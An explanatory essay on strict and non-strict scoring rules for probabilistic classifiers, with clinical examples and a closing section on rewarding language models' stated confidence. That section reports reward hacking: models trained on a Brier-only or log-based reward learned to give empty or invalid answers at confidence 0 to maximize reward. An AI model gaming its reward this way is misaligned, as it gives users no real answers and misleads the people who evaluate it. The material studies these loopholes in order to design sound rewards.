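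Calculating the bounded score directly from Assel and colleagues' set-up gives a cleaner test. The sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific one 0.19. The well-calibrated model scores 0.15, the overestimating one 0.18 and the underestimating one 0.20. Treating everyone scores 0.20 and treating no one 0.35. The bounded score reverses all but one of the Brier rankings that Assel and colleagues objected to. The exception is that the specific test still ranks slightly ahead of treating everyone, although they note that it is worse at a threshold of 5%. This ranking is reasonable because treating everyone has no net benefit at a threshold of 20%, and the range includes users near that threshold.

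One could also average net benefit over the range. By the formula above, this weights the elementary score at each threshold by $1/(2(1-\theta))$, the same weighting as the repaired version of absolute error. Between 5% and 20% this weight varies by less than a fifth, so the rankings will rarely change. *A Consequentialist Critique* objects to this average because net benefit gives every true positive the same value, whatever the patient's threshold. In the earlier example of prostate cancer screening, a patient who dreads the side effects gains less from treatment even when the cancer is real, so a true positive shouldn't count equally for everyone.

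### A breast-cancer example

Tamoxifen is a drug some women take to prevent breast cancer. *A Consequentialist Critique* cites three risk thresholds for recommending it: 1.66%, 2% and 3%. The paper compares four models on data from the US Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two are logistic regressions from earlier work, one with breast density as an input and one without. The other two use XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One of these was modified to use an internal decision threshold of 2% during training.

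| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier, 1.66% to 3% | Bounded log, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | **0.000545** | **0.0123** |

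The modified model has by far the worst Brier and log scores but the best bounded scores. An evaluator using the ordinary Brier score would reject the model that does best for the women whose treatment is in question. According to the paper, moderate changes to the bounds don't change the ranking. The paper reports no confidence intervals or standard errors for these results, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

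The bounded scores look small because they are totals over the range, not averages. Dividing the Brier totals by the width of the range, 0.0134, gives average elementary scores of 0.049 for the first three models and 0.041 for the modified one. A false alarm scores $2\theta$, which averages 0.0466 over this range, so giving tamoxifen to every woman would score at most 0.0466 whatever the cancer rate. The first three models are therefore worse than treating everyone, and outscoring them is only weak evidence that the modified model is good.

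Poor calibration probably explains the reversal. With AUCs near 0.6, a Brier score of 0.0263 implies that fewer than 3% of the women had cancer. Always predicting the overall rate would then give a log score below 0.135, better than any of the four models achieved. Recalibrating the models before comparing them might have removed the reversal. The example shows that a bounded score and a strict score can rank different models first on real data, but it is weaker evidence that a developer should accept bad probabilities outside the range in exchange for better decisions inside it.

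A baseline would have shown this. *A Consequentialist Critique* describes a skill score on which 0 means no better than always predicting the overall rate and 1 means perfect, but doesn't apply it here. If 2.7% of the women had cancer, the modified model would score about 0.1 and the other three about −0.1.

### Smooth weightings

A bounded score gives full weight to a user with a threshold of 20% and none to one with a threshold of 21%. A smooth weighting avoids this jump and can favour a range of thresholds while keeping the rule strict. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. This density is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so every Beta weighting gives a strict rule. Beta(1,1) is uniform and gives the Brier score.

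Zhu and colleagues call the resulting scores weighted Brier scores. They motivate these scores with patients whose risk thresholds differ, such as younger cancer patients who should have surgery once their risk reaches 10% and older ones who should have it only once their risk reaches 20%. A decision curve shows the net benefit at each threshold as if every patient shared that threshold, whereas a weighting can describe a mixture of thresholds.

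Zhu and colleagues suggest Beta(2,8) or Beta(3,15) for a population in which a miss is typically seven times as bad as a false alarm. Both densities peak at a threshold of 1/8, but Beta(3,15) is more concentrated around it, with 64% of its weight between 0.05 and 0.2, compared with 49% for Beta(2,8). The Beta(2,8) rule is strict, but it hardly penalizes errors among high probabilities because only 2% of its weight is above 0.5.

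Someone has to choose these numbers, and *A Consequentialist Critique* argues that clinicians can't easily say how spread out the thresholds are. It argues that even the peak is ambiguous, because it moves when thresholds are expressed as log-odds. Beta(2,8) peaks at 1/8 on the probability scale, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm, but at 1/5 on the log-odds scale, where a miss is only four times as bad. So a doctor who says that "seven to one is typical" hasn't specified which Beta distribution to use.

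Bounds on the threshold are easier to elicit. A threshold is too low if the harm of intervening outweighs any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would want that much certainty before acting. The bounds don't depend on the scale used for thresholds, although the weighting between them still does. For the tamoxifen range, spreading thresholds evenly in log-odds puts about 1.8 times as much weight on the bottom of the range as on the top. An evaluator who is confident about the bounds but wants a strict rule can add a small multiple of the Brier score to the bounded score. This gives every threshold some weight and will rarely change the ranking.

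The H-measure, which David Hand proposed in 2009, also uses Beta weightings but isn't a strict rule. Hand wanted an alternative to AUC, whose implied weighting of costs depends on the classifier being evaluated. The H-measure fixes the weighting in advance. But Zhu and colleagues explain that it assesses only discrimination, not calibration. Halving every probability doesn't change the H-measure but would usually worsen a weighted Brier score with the same weighting.

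Hand recommended reporting the H-measure twice, once with the researcher's own weighting and once with Beta(2,2) as a common standard. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a different standard for unbalanced data, Beta($\pi_1+1$, $\pi_0+1$), where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the class frequencies. This distribution peaks at $\pi_1$, so it changes with the data. (The paper says that it reduces to Beta(2,2) when the classes are balanced, but the formula gives Beta(1.5,1.5), which is flatter.) Such a default avoids the need to elicit misclassification costs, but it ties them to class frequencies, even though a disease isn't more harmful to miss because it is rare.

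### What clinical guidance recommends

The most detailed recent guidance puts non-strict measures first. The journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It assesses 32 measures and recommends four items as essential:

- AUC;
- a calibration plot;
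- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome.

In the 2024 version, Van Calster and colleagues describe the Brier and log scores as acceptable but not essential. They prefer to look at discrimination and calibration separately, to see how a model might be improved. They also say that strict scores are more useful for selecting and comparing models, which wasn't their main concern. This narrows the conflict with the case for strict rules, which is strongest when an evaluator has to rank models before knowing how people will use them.

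Andrew Vickers, who helped introduce decision curves, is an author of both this guidance and the critique of the Brier score, so the two aren't independent. The guidance also labels expected calibration error "strictly proper", although a model that always predicts the overall frequency gets a perfect score on it.

Other guidance combines the two kinds of measure. Hoessly recommends reporting the Brier score with calibration measures and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and comparing Brier scores only within the same population. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* suggests the Brier score as a summary of overall accuracy, plus threshold-dependent measures when a device's output triggers action at an explicit threshold. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* is more critical of threshold-dependent measures such as accuracy and F1, because they don't measure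 calibration and doctors often need the patient's absolute risk.

If a surgeon uses ADNEX only to choose between two operations at a risk threshold of 10%, net benefit at 10% is the right score. If the surgeon also tells the patient her estimated risk, errors that don't cross the threshold matter too, and net benefit at 10% doesn't measure them.

### A fixed number of places

Some users can't act on everyone above a threshold. A hospital with $K$ free beds in intensive care has to choose $K$ patients, however high or low their probabilities are. Let $P$ be the number of patients who need a bed and $TP$ the number of those who get one. Then there are $K-TP$ false alarms and $P-TP$ misses, and the total elementary score is

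$$2\theta(K-TP)+2(1-\theta)(P-TP)=2\bigl[\theta K+(1-\theta)P-TP\bigr].$$

Everything except $TP$ is the same for all classifiers, so the best classifier puts the most patients in need among its top $K$. The costs no longer affect the ranking. *A Consequentialist Critique* uses this argument to show that net benefit, precision (the share of selected patients who need a bed) and recall (the share of patients in need who are selected) all rank classifiers in the same order when $K$ is fixed.

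No scoring rule of the kind discussed so far, strict or non-strict, can do this. Whether a patient gets a bed depends on the other patients' probabilities as well as their own, so the loss isn't an average of separate losses for each prediction.

A strict score can rank a less useful classifier above a more useful one. The earlier classifier A outputs 0.02 for half the cases and 0.8 for the other half. Dividing its outputs by ten raises its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.35, which is worse than the 0.24 for always predicting 0.41. But if the hospital has beds for half the patients, the divided outputs still select the higher-risk half, and 80% of the beds go to patients who need them. With the constant forecast, the hospital can only fill the beds at random, and 41% go to patients who need them.

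If the number of places will vary, *A Consequentialist Critique* recommends AUC, which depends only on the ranking. Both recommendations assume that there are fewer places than people who would benefit from one. If a hospital has ten free beds and four patients who might need one, it has to decide whether each patient is sick enough to admit, so the cost threshold matters again.

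## Which strict rule should be used, and at what cost?

Under every strict rule, only the true probabilities get the best expected score, so the choice among these rules depends on how much they penalize other predictions. Evaluators mostly choose between the log score and the Brier score, which differ most on confident mistakes.

### Extreme errors

Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.000001 in one of 1,000 test cases. That case has a log score of 13.8, so it adds 0.0138 to the mean. Its binary Brier score is just under 1, the maximum, so it adds just under 0.001. If the classifier had given the true class a probability of exactly zero, the case would add 0.001 to the mean Brier score, but the mean log score would be infinite, however good the other 999 predictions were.

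Ferrer and Ramos see this as a reason to use the log score in high-stakes applications, where very high and very low probabilities have to be right. Suppose 1% of patients with a certain test result have a disease. Predicting 0.000001 and predicting 0.02 both add about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, although the first would lead almost any doctor to dismiss the disease. The same predictions add 0.082 and 0.003 to the expected log score. More generally, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that when an event is less likely than not, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast that is more than twice the true probability. They suggest that the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence is less dangerous.

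The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log score too harsh. In a 1998 passage that *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes, he objected to its implication that "wrongly describing something extremely improbable as having zero probability is an unforgivable sin". He also objected to how heavily it weights small differences between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecast of one in a million scores 2.3 worse than a forecast of one in 100,000, the same gap as between forecasts of 1% and 10%. Few test sets are large enough to show which of the two smaller probabilities was closer to the truth.

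I find Selten's objection convincing where nobody acts on such small probabilities, but much less convincing for a nuclear plant or cancer screening. An evaluator can also compromise by clipping binary predictions to a range such as 0.0001 to 0.9999 before taking the log score. This caps the loss at about 9.2. The rule remains proper but is no longer strict, because all predictions below 0.0001 get the same score for a given outcome.

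### Should the other classes count?

A scoring rule is local if the score depends only on the forecast probability of the true class. With two classes, every scoring rule is local, because that probability determines the other. With three or more classes, the log score is the only smooth proper rule that is local, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

To see why, let the loss be $f(q_i)$ when class $i$ occurs. The expected loss is $\sum_i p_i f(q_i)$, and the predicted probabilities have to add up to 1. For $\mathbf q=\mathbf p$ to be the minimum, a small shift of probability from one class to another must not change the expected loss, so

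$$p_i f'(p_i)=p_j f'(p_j)\quad\text{for every pair of classes.}$$

With three classes, $p_i$ and $p_j$ can vary independently as long as their sum is below 1. Therefore $x f'(x)$ must be constant, which means $f(x) = a \log x + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues that evaluators should always include the log score because other rules can be "implausible", meaning that a forecast can give the outcome any number of times more probability than a rival and still get a worse score. The Brier score has this defect. If class 1 occurs, the forecast (0.1, 0.9, 0) has a Brier score of 1.62, while (0, 0.5, 0.5), which gave class 1 no probability, has a better score of 1.50. Du's own examples concern continuous quantities. In one, a forecast has two separate humps with almost no probability between them, and the continuous ranked probability score,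 which is popular with meteorologists, gives its best score when the outcome falls between them.

Such rankings look absurd because each concerns a single outcome. On average, the Brier score still favours the correct forecast. If the right probabilities are (0.1, 0.9, 0), the forecast that states them has an expected Brier score of 0.18, and its rival has 0.60. Du concedes that locality doesn't by itself show which rules are better. The probabilities of the wrong classes can also matter to users. When class 1 occurs, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same log score, but a user who picks the most probable class would be right with the second and would have to choose between two tied classes with the first. The Brier score is 0.50 for the first and 0.375 for the second.

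Du also argues that differences in log score have a direct meaning. With base-2 logarithms, a classifier that scores one bit better than another gave the true class twice as much probability, on a geometric average. In the earlier two-group example, the classifier that outputs 0.8 and 0.6 beats the constant 0.7 by 0.024 in natural logarithms, so it gives the true class about 2.4% more probability by the same average. For binary classification, the Brier score seems to have a comparable interpretation as the average loss of users whose cost thresholds are spread evenly, contrary to Du's view that nonlocal rules have none.

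The Brier score also works better for incomplete forecasts. In *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, Resin (2023) studies "top lists", which give probabilities for only the few most likely classes. He finds a measure based on the Brier score particularly well suited to comparing them with single-class predictions and full distributions. The log score works badly for single-class predictions because, if we treat each predicted class as having probability 1, a single mistake makes the mean score infinite.

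Machete found no generally accepted criterion for choosing one strict rule over another, and locality has not become one. Locality is a good reason to report the log score, but only a weak reason to distrust the Brier score.

### Rewarding the correct top class

Another complaint about both the Brier score and the log score is that they can favour a forecast that puts the wrong class on top. *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) considers a case in which the second of three classes is the true one. The forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) puts the wrong class on top, but it has a better Brier score (0.52 against 0.65) and a better log score (0.71 against 1.08) than (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), which puts the right class on top. This can't happen with two classes, because the top class always has more than half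 the probability.

Ahmadian and colleagues call a rule "superior" if every forecast that gives the right class the highest probability scores better than every forecast that doesn't. To make the Brier and log scores superior, they add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong. With $K$ classes, the penalty is $(K-1)/K$ for the Brier score and $\log K$ for the log score. These are the worst scores a forecast can get when its top class is right, so a forecast whose top class is wrong always scores worse once the penalty is added.

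The proof that the penalized rules are strictly proper assumes that a truthful forecast never incurs the penalty, but a truthful forecast of 0.7 gives the wrong class the higher probability 30% of the time and is then penalized. The conclusion still holds, because the penalty is a multiple of zero-one loss, which is proper, and adding a proper rule to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule. Predicting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss from both parts, and any other prediction raises the expected loss from the strictly proper part.

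This repair depends on how the rule treats ties for the top class. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) distinguishes three conventions:

- **Credit one tied class, chosen by a fixed order.** Zero-one loss is then proper, so the penalized rules are strict.
- **Credit every tied class.** A 50–50 forecast never incurs the penalty. Suppose the right probability is 0.7. The truthful forecast has an expected penalized Brier score of $0.42+0.3\times0.5=0.57$, while the 50–50 forecast scores 0.50. The rule is improper.
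- **Credit no tied class.** If the right probability is exactly 0.5, the truthful forecast always incurs the penalty and scores 1.00. Announcing 0.51 lowers this to about 0.75, so this rule is improper as well.

Ahmadian and colleagues' printed algorithm uses the second convention, and so does their released code, according to *Minimal Superior Penalties*. With two classes, a 50–50 forecast then scores better on average than the true probabilities whenever the more probable class has a probability below 0.75 (about 0.77 for the penalized log score). Neural networks rarely output exact ties, so this probably had little effect on the published experiments, but anyone who knew the rule could exploit it.

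In those experiments, Ahmadian and colleagues trained convolutional networks on nine datasets, mostly of sensor readings, and used each score to decide when to stop training or which saved version of the network to keep. The penalized scores led to a higher F1 than the ordinary ones in all 36 comparisons, by 0.03 to 8.57 percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect, because F1 depends only on the labels and the penalty gives extra weight to getting the labels right. The comparison doesn't show whether the selected networks had better probabilities.

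### Sampling noise

Some rules need more test cases than others to separate two classifiers. Zero-one loss separates them only on cases where their outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose two classifiers disagree about the label in 40 of 1,000 cases, and one is right in 24 of these and the other in 16. Their error rates differ by 0.8 percentage points, and the 960 cases where they agree don't affect that difference. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would occur more than a quarter of the time.

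A strict score uses every case on which the two outputs differ at all. In the two-group example, the constant classifier and the better one always choose the same label, so their error rates are identical however many cases are tested. With the Brier score, an ordinary test at the 5% level detects the difference 80% of the time with about 630 cases. The number is almost the same for the log score.

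Outliers can cancel this advantage, especially under the log score. The better classifier's expected lead in that example is 0.024. If it gave the true class a probability of 0.000001 in two of 1,000 cases, those cases would add 0.028 to its mean log score, which is more than its lead. They would add only 0.002 to its mean Brier score, where its lead is 0.010. Two such failures are strong evidence that the classifier is overconfident if the test labels are reliable, but if some labels are wrong, the log score may be penalizing correct predictions.

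Serafini and colleagues calculated how often each score would favor the better of two earthquake forecasts. One forecast gives each of 10,000 map cells a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gives each cell a third of that chance. They counted a score as favoring a forecast only if the confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero.

| Forecast that is right | Log score picks it | Brier score picks it | Log score picks neither | Brier score picks neither |
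|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per cell | 30% | 21% | 70% | 79% |
| 0.033% per cell | 15% | 15% | 85% | 85% |

The error rate can't separate the two forecasts, since both give probabilities below one half in every cell. The forecasts tie on the log score at about 6.1 earthquakes per 10,000 cells and on the Brier score at about 6.7. After exactly 12 earthquakes, the lower end of the confidence interval is 6.2, which is high enough to separate the forecasts on the log score but not on the Brier score. The log score's entire advantage in the first row, 30% against 21%, comes from that one count, so the gap is poor evidence that the log score is more powerful in general. It is clearer that even 10,000 cases usually aren't enough when the events are this rare.

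*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that continuous scores give more stable rankings than accuracy. It studied how developers of language models use small models to predict which choices, such as training data, will work best for large ones. On each of 30 benchmarks, it compared the usual measure, such as accuracy or the share of programs that pass their tests, with bits-per-byte, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

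For each measure, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and the noise is how much one model's score varies across the last few saved versions of its training run, both relative to the mean score. They also checked how often two models with 150 million parameters ranked in the same order as the corresponding models with 1 billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual measure | Signal-to-noise, bits-per-byte | Same order, usual measure | Same order, bits-per-byte |
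|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score over all 30 benchmarks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Agreement improved on 90% of the benchmarks. The largest gains came on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Small models have near-zero accuracy on these tasks whatever data they are trained on, but the probability they give to the correct answer can still rise.

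Two qualifications apply. The noise here comes from training, so the study doesn't measure how many test questions each score needs. And agreement means that a measure predicts its own ranking at the larger size, so a developer who ultimately cares about accuracy also needs bits-per-byte to track accuracy. (Bits-per-byte isn't quite the log score, either. If two answers are equally likely and one is twice as long, dividing each loss by the answer's own length makes it optimal to give the shorter answer a probability of 2/3.)

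### Training

Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the classifier's parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss. This requires a loss that changes when the output changes slightly. An elementary score jumps at its threshold and is constant on each side, so its slope is zero everywhere else. For example, raising a positive case's output from 0.2 to 0.21 is an improvement, but the zero-one loss stays at 1, so the case gives the algorithm no direction in which to adjust the parameters.

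A neural network for binary classification typically computes the log-odds of class 1 and converts them to a probability $q$. When the true class is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is $-(1-q)$ for the log score and $-2q(1-q)^2$ for the Brier score.

| Output for a positive case | Slope, log score | Slope, Brier score | Slope, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.19 | 0 |
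| 0.2 | −0.80 | −0.26 | 0 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −0.002 | 0 |

The log score's gradient with respect to a network's logits is largest for confident errors, while the Brier score's gradient is close to zero for them. So although both rules are strict, a network trained on the Brier score may be slow to correct these errors. The small gradient is an advantage when the label itself is wrong.

Bounded-threshold scores also have flat stretches. With bounds of 0.05 and 0.2, the score has zero slope for a positive case with an output of 0.01, even though that output is on the wrong side of every threshold in the range. The penalty in the "superior" rules is flat in the same way, so adding it to a training loss would not affect training. Ahmadian and colleagues use it only to evaluate networks, during and after training.

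A developer can still train with one rule and evaluate with another. For example, someone with a single known threshold can train on the log score and then use the elementary score to choose among the finished models.

### Normalized scores

Strict scores are hard to interpret on their own. If 1% of cases are positive, even a classifier that outputs 0.01 for every case gets a Brier score of $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$, which sounds excellent. Its log score is 0.056.

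The normalized scores that Ferrer and Ramos use, as in the earlier tables, avoid this problem by dividing each score by that of a classifier that always outputs the priors. With $P_i$ as the frequency of class $i$ in the test data, the baselines are

$$-\sum_i P_i\log P_i\ \text{ for the log score},\qquad \sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\ \text{ for the Brier score}$$

(if the Brier score is divided by $K$, the second must be too). The table shows this for the earlier scan example at 1% prevalence, using the best possible classifier. For the error rate, the baseline flags nobody.

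| Score | Always outputs 0.01 | Best classifier | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0055 | 0.55 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.024 | 0.43 |
| Error rate | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

The same classifier removes 45% of the baseline loss under one strict rule and 57% under the other, so normalized values are comparable only within a rule. Classifier A from the earlier examples, where 41% of cases are positive, has a much higher Brier score (0.090) than the scan classifier, but its normalized score of 0.37 shows that it improves more on the priors alone.

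The baseline is also the "uncertainty" term in the decomposition of a proper score, as *Calibration in Context* (2026) explains. Dividing that decomposition by the uncertainty gives

$$\text{normalized score}=1+\frac{\text{calibration}-\text{resolution}}{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

A classifier beats the baseline exactly when it gains more by telling cases apart than it loses through miscalibration. Classifier B's score is $1+(0.092-0.152)/0.242=0.75$ times the baseline's.

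Weather forecasters usually report one minus the normalized Brier score and call it the Brier skill score. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does this too, but compares log scores by subtracting one model's from the other's. Subtraction cancels the loss that even a perfect forecaster would have and leaves only the difference in excess loss. This is also true for Brier scores.

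Dividing by the baseline score doesn't change the ranking of classifiers on one test set, because they all have the same denominator. But the denominator can be noisy. A test set of 1,000 cases drawn at 1% prevalence will often contain as few as 7 positives or as many as 13, so the baseline Brier score can range from about 0.007 to 0.013. An infinite log score remains infinite after normalization.

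Other ways of comparing a forecast with a baseline can make a rule improper. Serafini and colleagues examined the parimutuel gambling score, which researchers have used to rank earthquake forecasts. Forecasters bet against one another, and each one's reward depends on how their probability compares with the average of all the bets, including their own. Suppose the right probability is 0.001 and a forecaster bets only against a reference forecast of 0.004. Saying 0.001 earns an expected reward of 0.00090, but saying 0 earns 0.00100. In the comparison over 10,000 cells, with a reference forecast of 0.005, this score picked the wrong forecast 33% of the time when the right probability was 0.001, and it almost never picked the right one.

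## How are the two kinds of rule used to score language models' confidence?

A language model that answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right acts as a binary classifier of its own correctness. The input is the question and the answer, class 1 means that the answer is right, and the stated confidence $q$ is the predicted probability of class 1. Unlike a scan classifier, which can't change whether the patient is sick, a language model chooses its answer, and that choice affects the probability $p$ that it has to predict. Scoring the model's confidence can therefore change which answers it gives.

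Most benchmarks ignore a model's confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

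### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. A target of 0 is ordinary accuracy. The penalty is 1 at a target of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the journal version corrects it.)

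This score is net benefit again, with right answers as true positives and wrong answers as false positives. So if the model answers whenever $q>t$, a confidence target is a proper but non-strict rule for its confidence in a fixed set of answers. Suppose the target is 0.75 and an answer has a 99% chance of being right. The model gives the answer whether its confidence is 0.76 or 0.99, and its expected score is $0.99-0.01\times3=0.96$ points either way, although a confidence of 0.76 is far too low.

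Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the target $t$ because a model that isn't told the penalty has to compromise. A model that often guesses does well when the penalty is small and badly when it is large. If the prompt states the target, one model can be best at every target by answering exactly when $p>t$, which they call "behavioral calibration".

The journal version tests whether stated targets change which methods look worthwhile. In the method tested, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who cares about accuracy would reject it. With a stated target of 0.5, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

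### Adding a Brier score to a correctness reward

A strict rule can score the stated confidence directly, but it needs a separate reward for correct answers because it only rewards the model for knowing how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a model is rewarded only by the Brier score with the sign reversed. If its answer has probability $p$ of being right and it states a confidence of $q=p$, its expected reward is $-p(1-p)$. An answer with an even chance of being right gets $-0.25$ on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets 0, the highest possible score.

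Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a right answer. With $a=1$ if the answer is right and $a=0$ if it is wrong, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2 .$$

By the algebra that proved the Brier score strict, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

For any given answer, the best confidence is $q=p$, which gives an expected score of $p^2$. That score increases with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

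The reward for a correct answer must be large enough that an answer less likely to be right never has a higher expected reward. If a right answer earns $\lambda$ points, a model that states $q=p$ has an expected reward of $\lambda p-L(p)$, where $L$ is Savage's curve. This expected reward never falls as $p$ rises if the slope of $L$ never exceeds $\lambda$. The Brier curve has slope $1-2p$, which is at most 1, so one point is just enough. With half a point, the expected reward would be $p^2-p/2$, and an answer certain to be wrong would have a higher expected reward than one with a chance of being right between 0 and 50%.

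The log score's curve has slope $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is enough for every $p$. The table shows the expected reward when the model states $q=p$. In the last two columns, a right answer earns one point.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier term alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
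| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the log term, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with confidence 0, scores higher on average than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. With a correctness reward of 10 points, this happens only for answers with less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right, which would rarely matter in practice.

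Damani and colleagues tested the Brier and log terms on a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Training with the Brier term gave 34.4% accuracy. With the log term, the model learned to give an invalid answer at confidence 0 almost every time, and its accuracy fell to 0. The prompt had allowed this response if the model was unsure, which probably made the loophole easier to find.

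Some recent rewards for confidence aren't proper at all. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives two examples, one of which penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

### Results of training with a strict reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

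| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Brier score, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
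| **Correctness plus Brier** | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correctness, with half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

As the derivation predicts, the model trained only on the Brier score gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0 and got a perfect score. The Brier score alone is therefore a poor way to compare language models that give different answers. A model that is right 10% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.1 scores 0.09, which is better than the 0.25 scored by a model that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5. With the correctness point, their expected rewards are 0.01 and 0.25, which ranks the more useful model first.

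The model trained only on correctness gave confidence scores near 1 almost every time, so its Brier score and calibration error both equal its error rate of 37%. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy only slightly. But a model that is right 62.1% of the time could get a Brier score of 0.235 by always giving 0.621 as its confidence, and the model trained with the Brier term got 0.21. Most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence, and much less came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

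The log term didn't lead to deliberately wrong answers on HotpotQA, though its results were slightly worse. Damani and colleagues think that whether a model exploits the loophole depends on the data and the model's size.

The last row nearly compares the two approaches directly, because half credit for abstaining amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Training with half credit improved calibration much less than the Brier term did. However, the test favours the strict reward because it measures stated confidence, which abstention training doesn't teach. Damani and colleagues also had to tell the abstaining model never to abstain to measure its confidence.

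In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same calibration error and a better Brier score (0.15 vs. 0.17), but it requires training and running a second large model.

*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a strict rule without reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes a model with a "tokenized Brier score", which is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the available confidence value closest to the right one.

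### The strict reward as an average over targets

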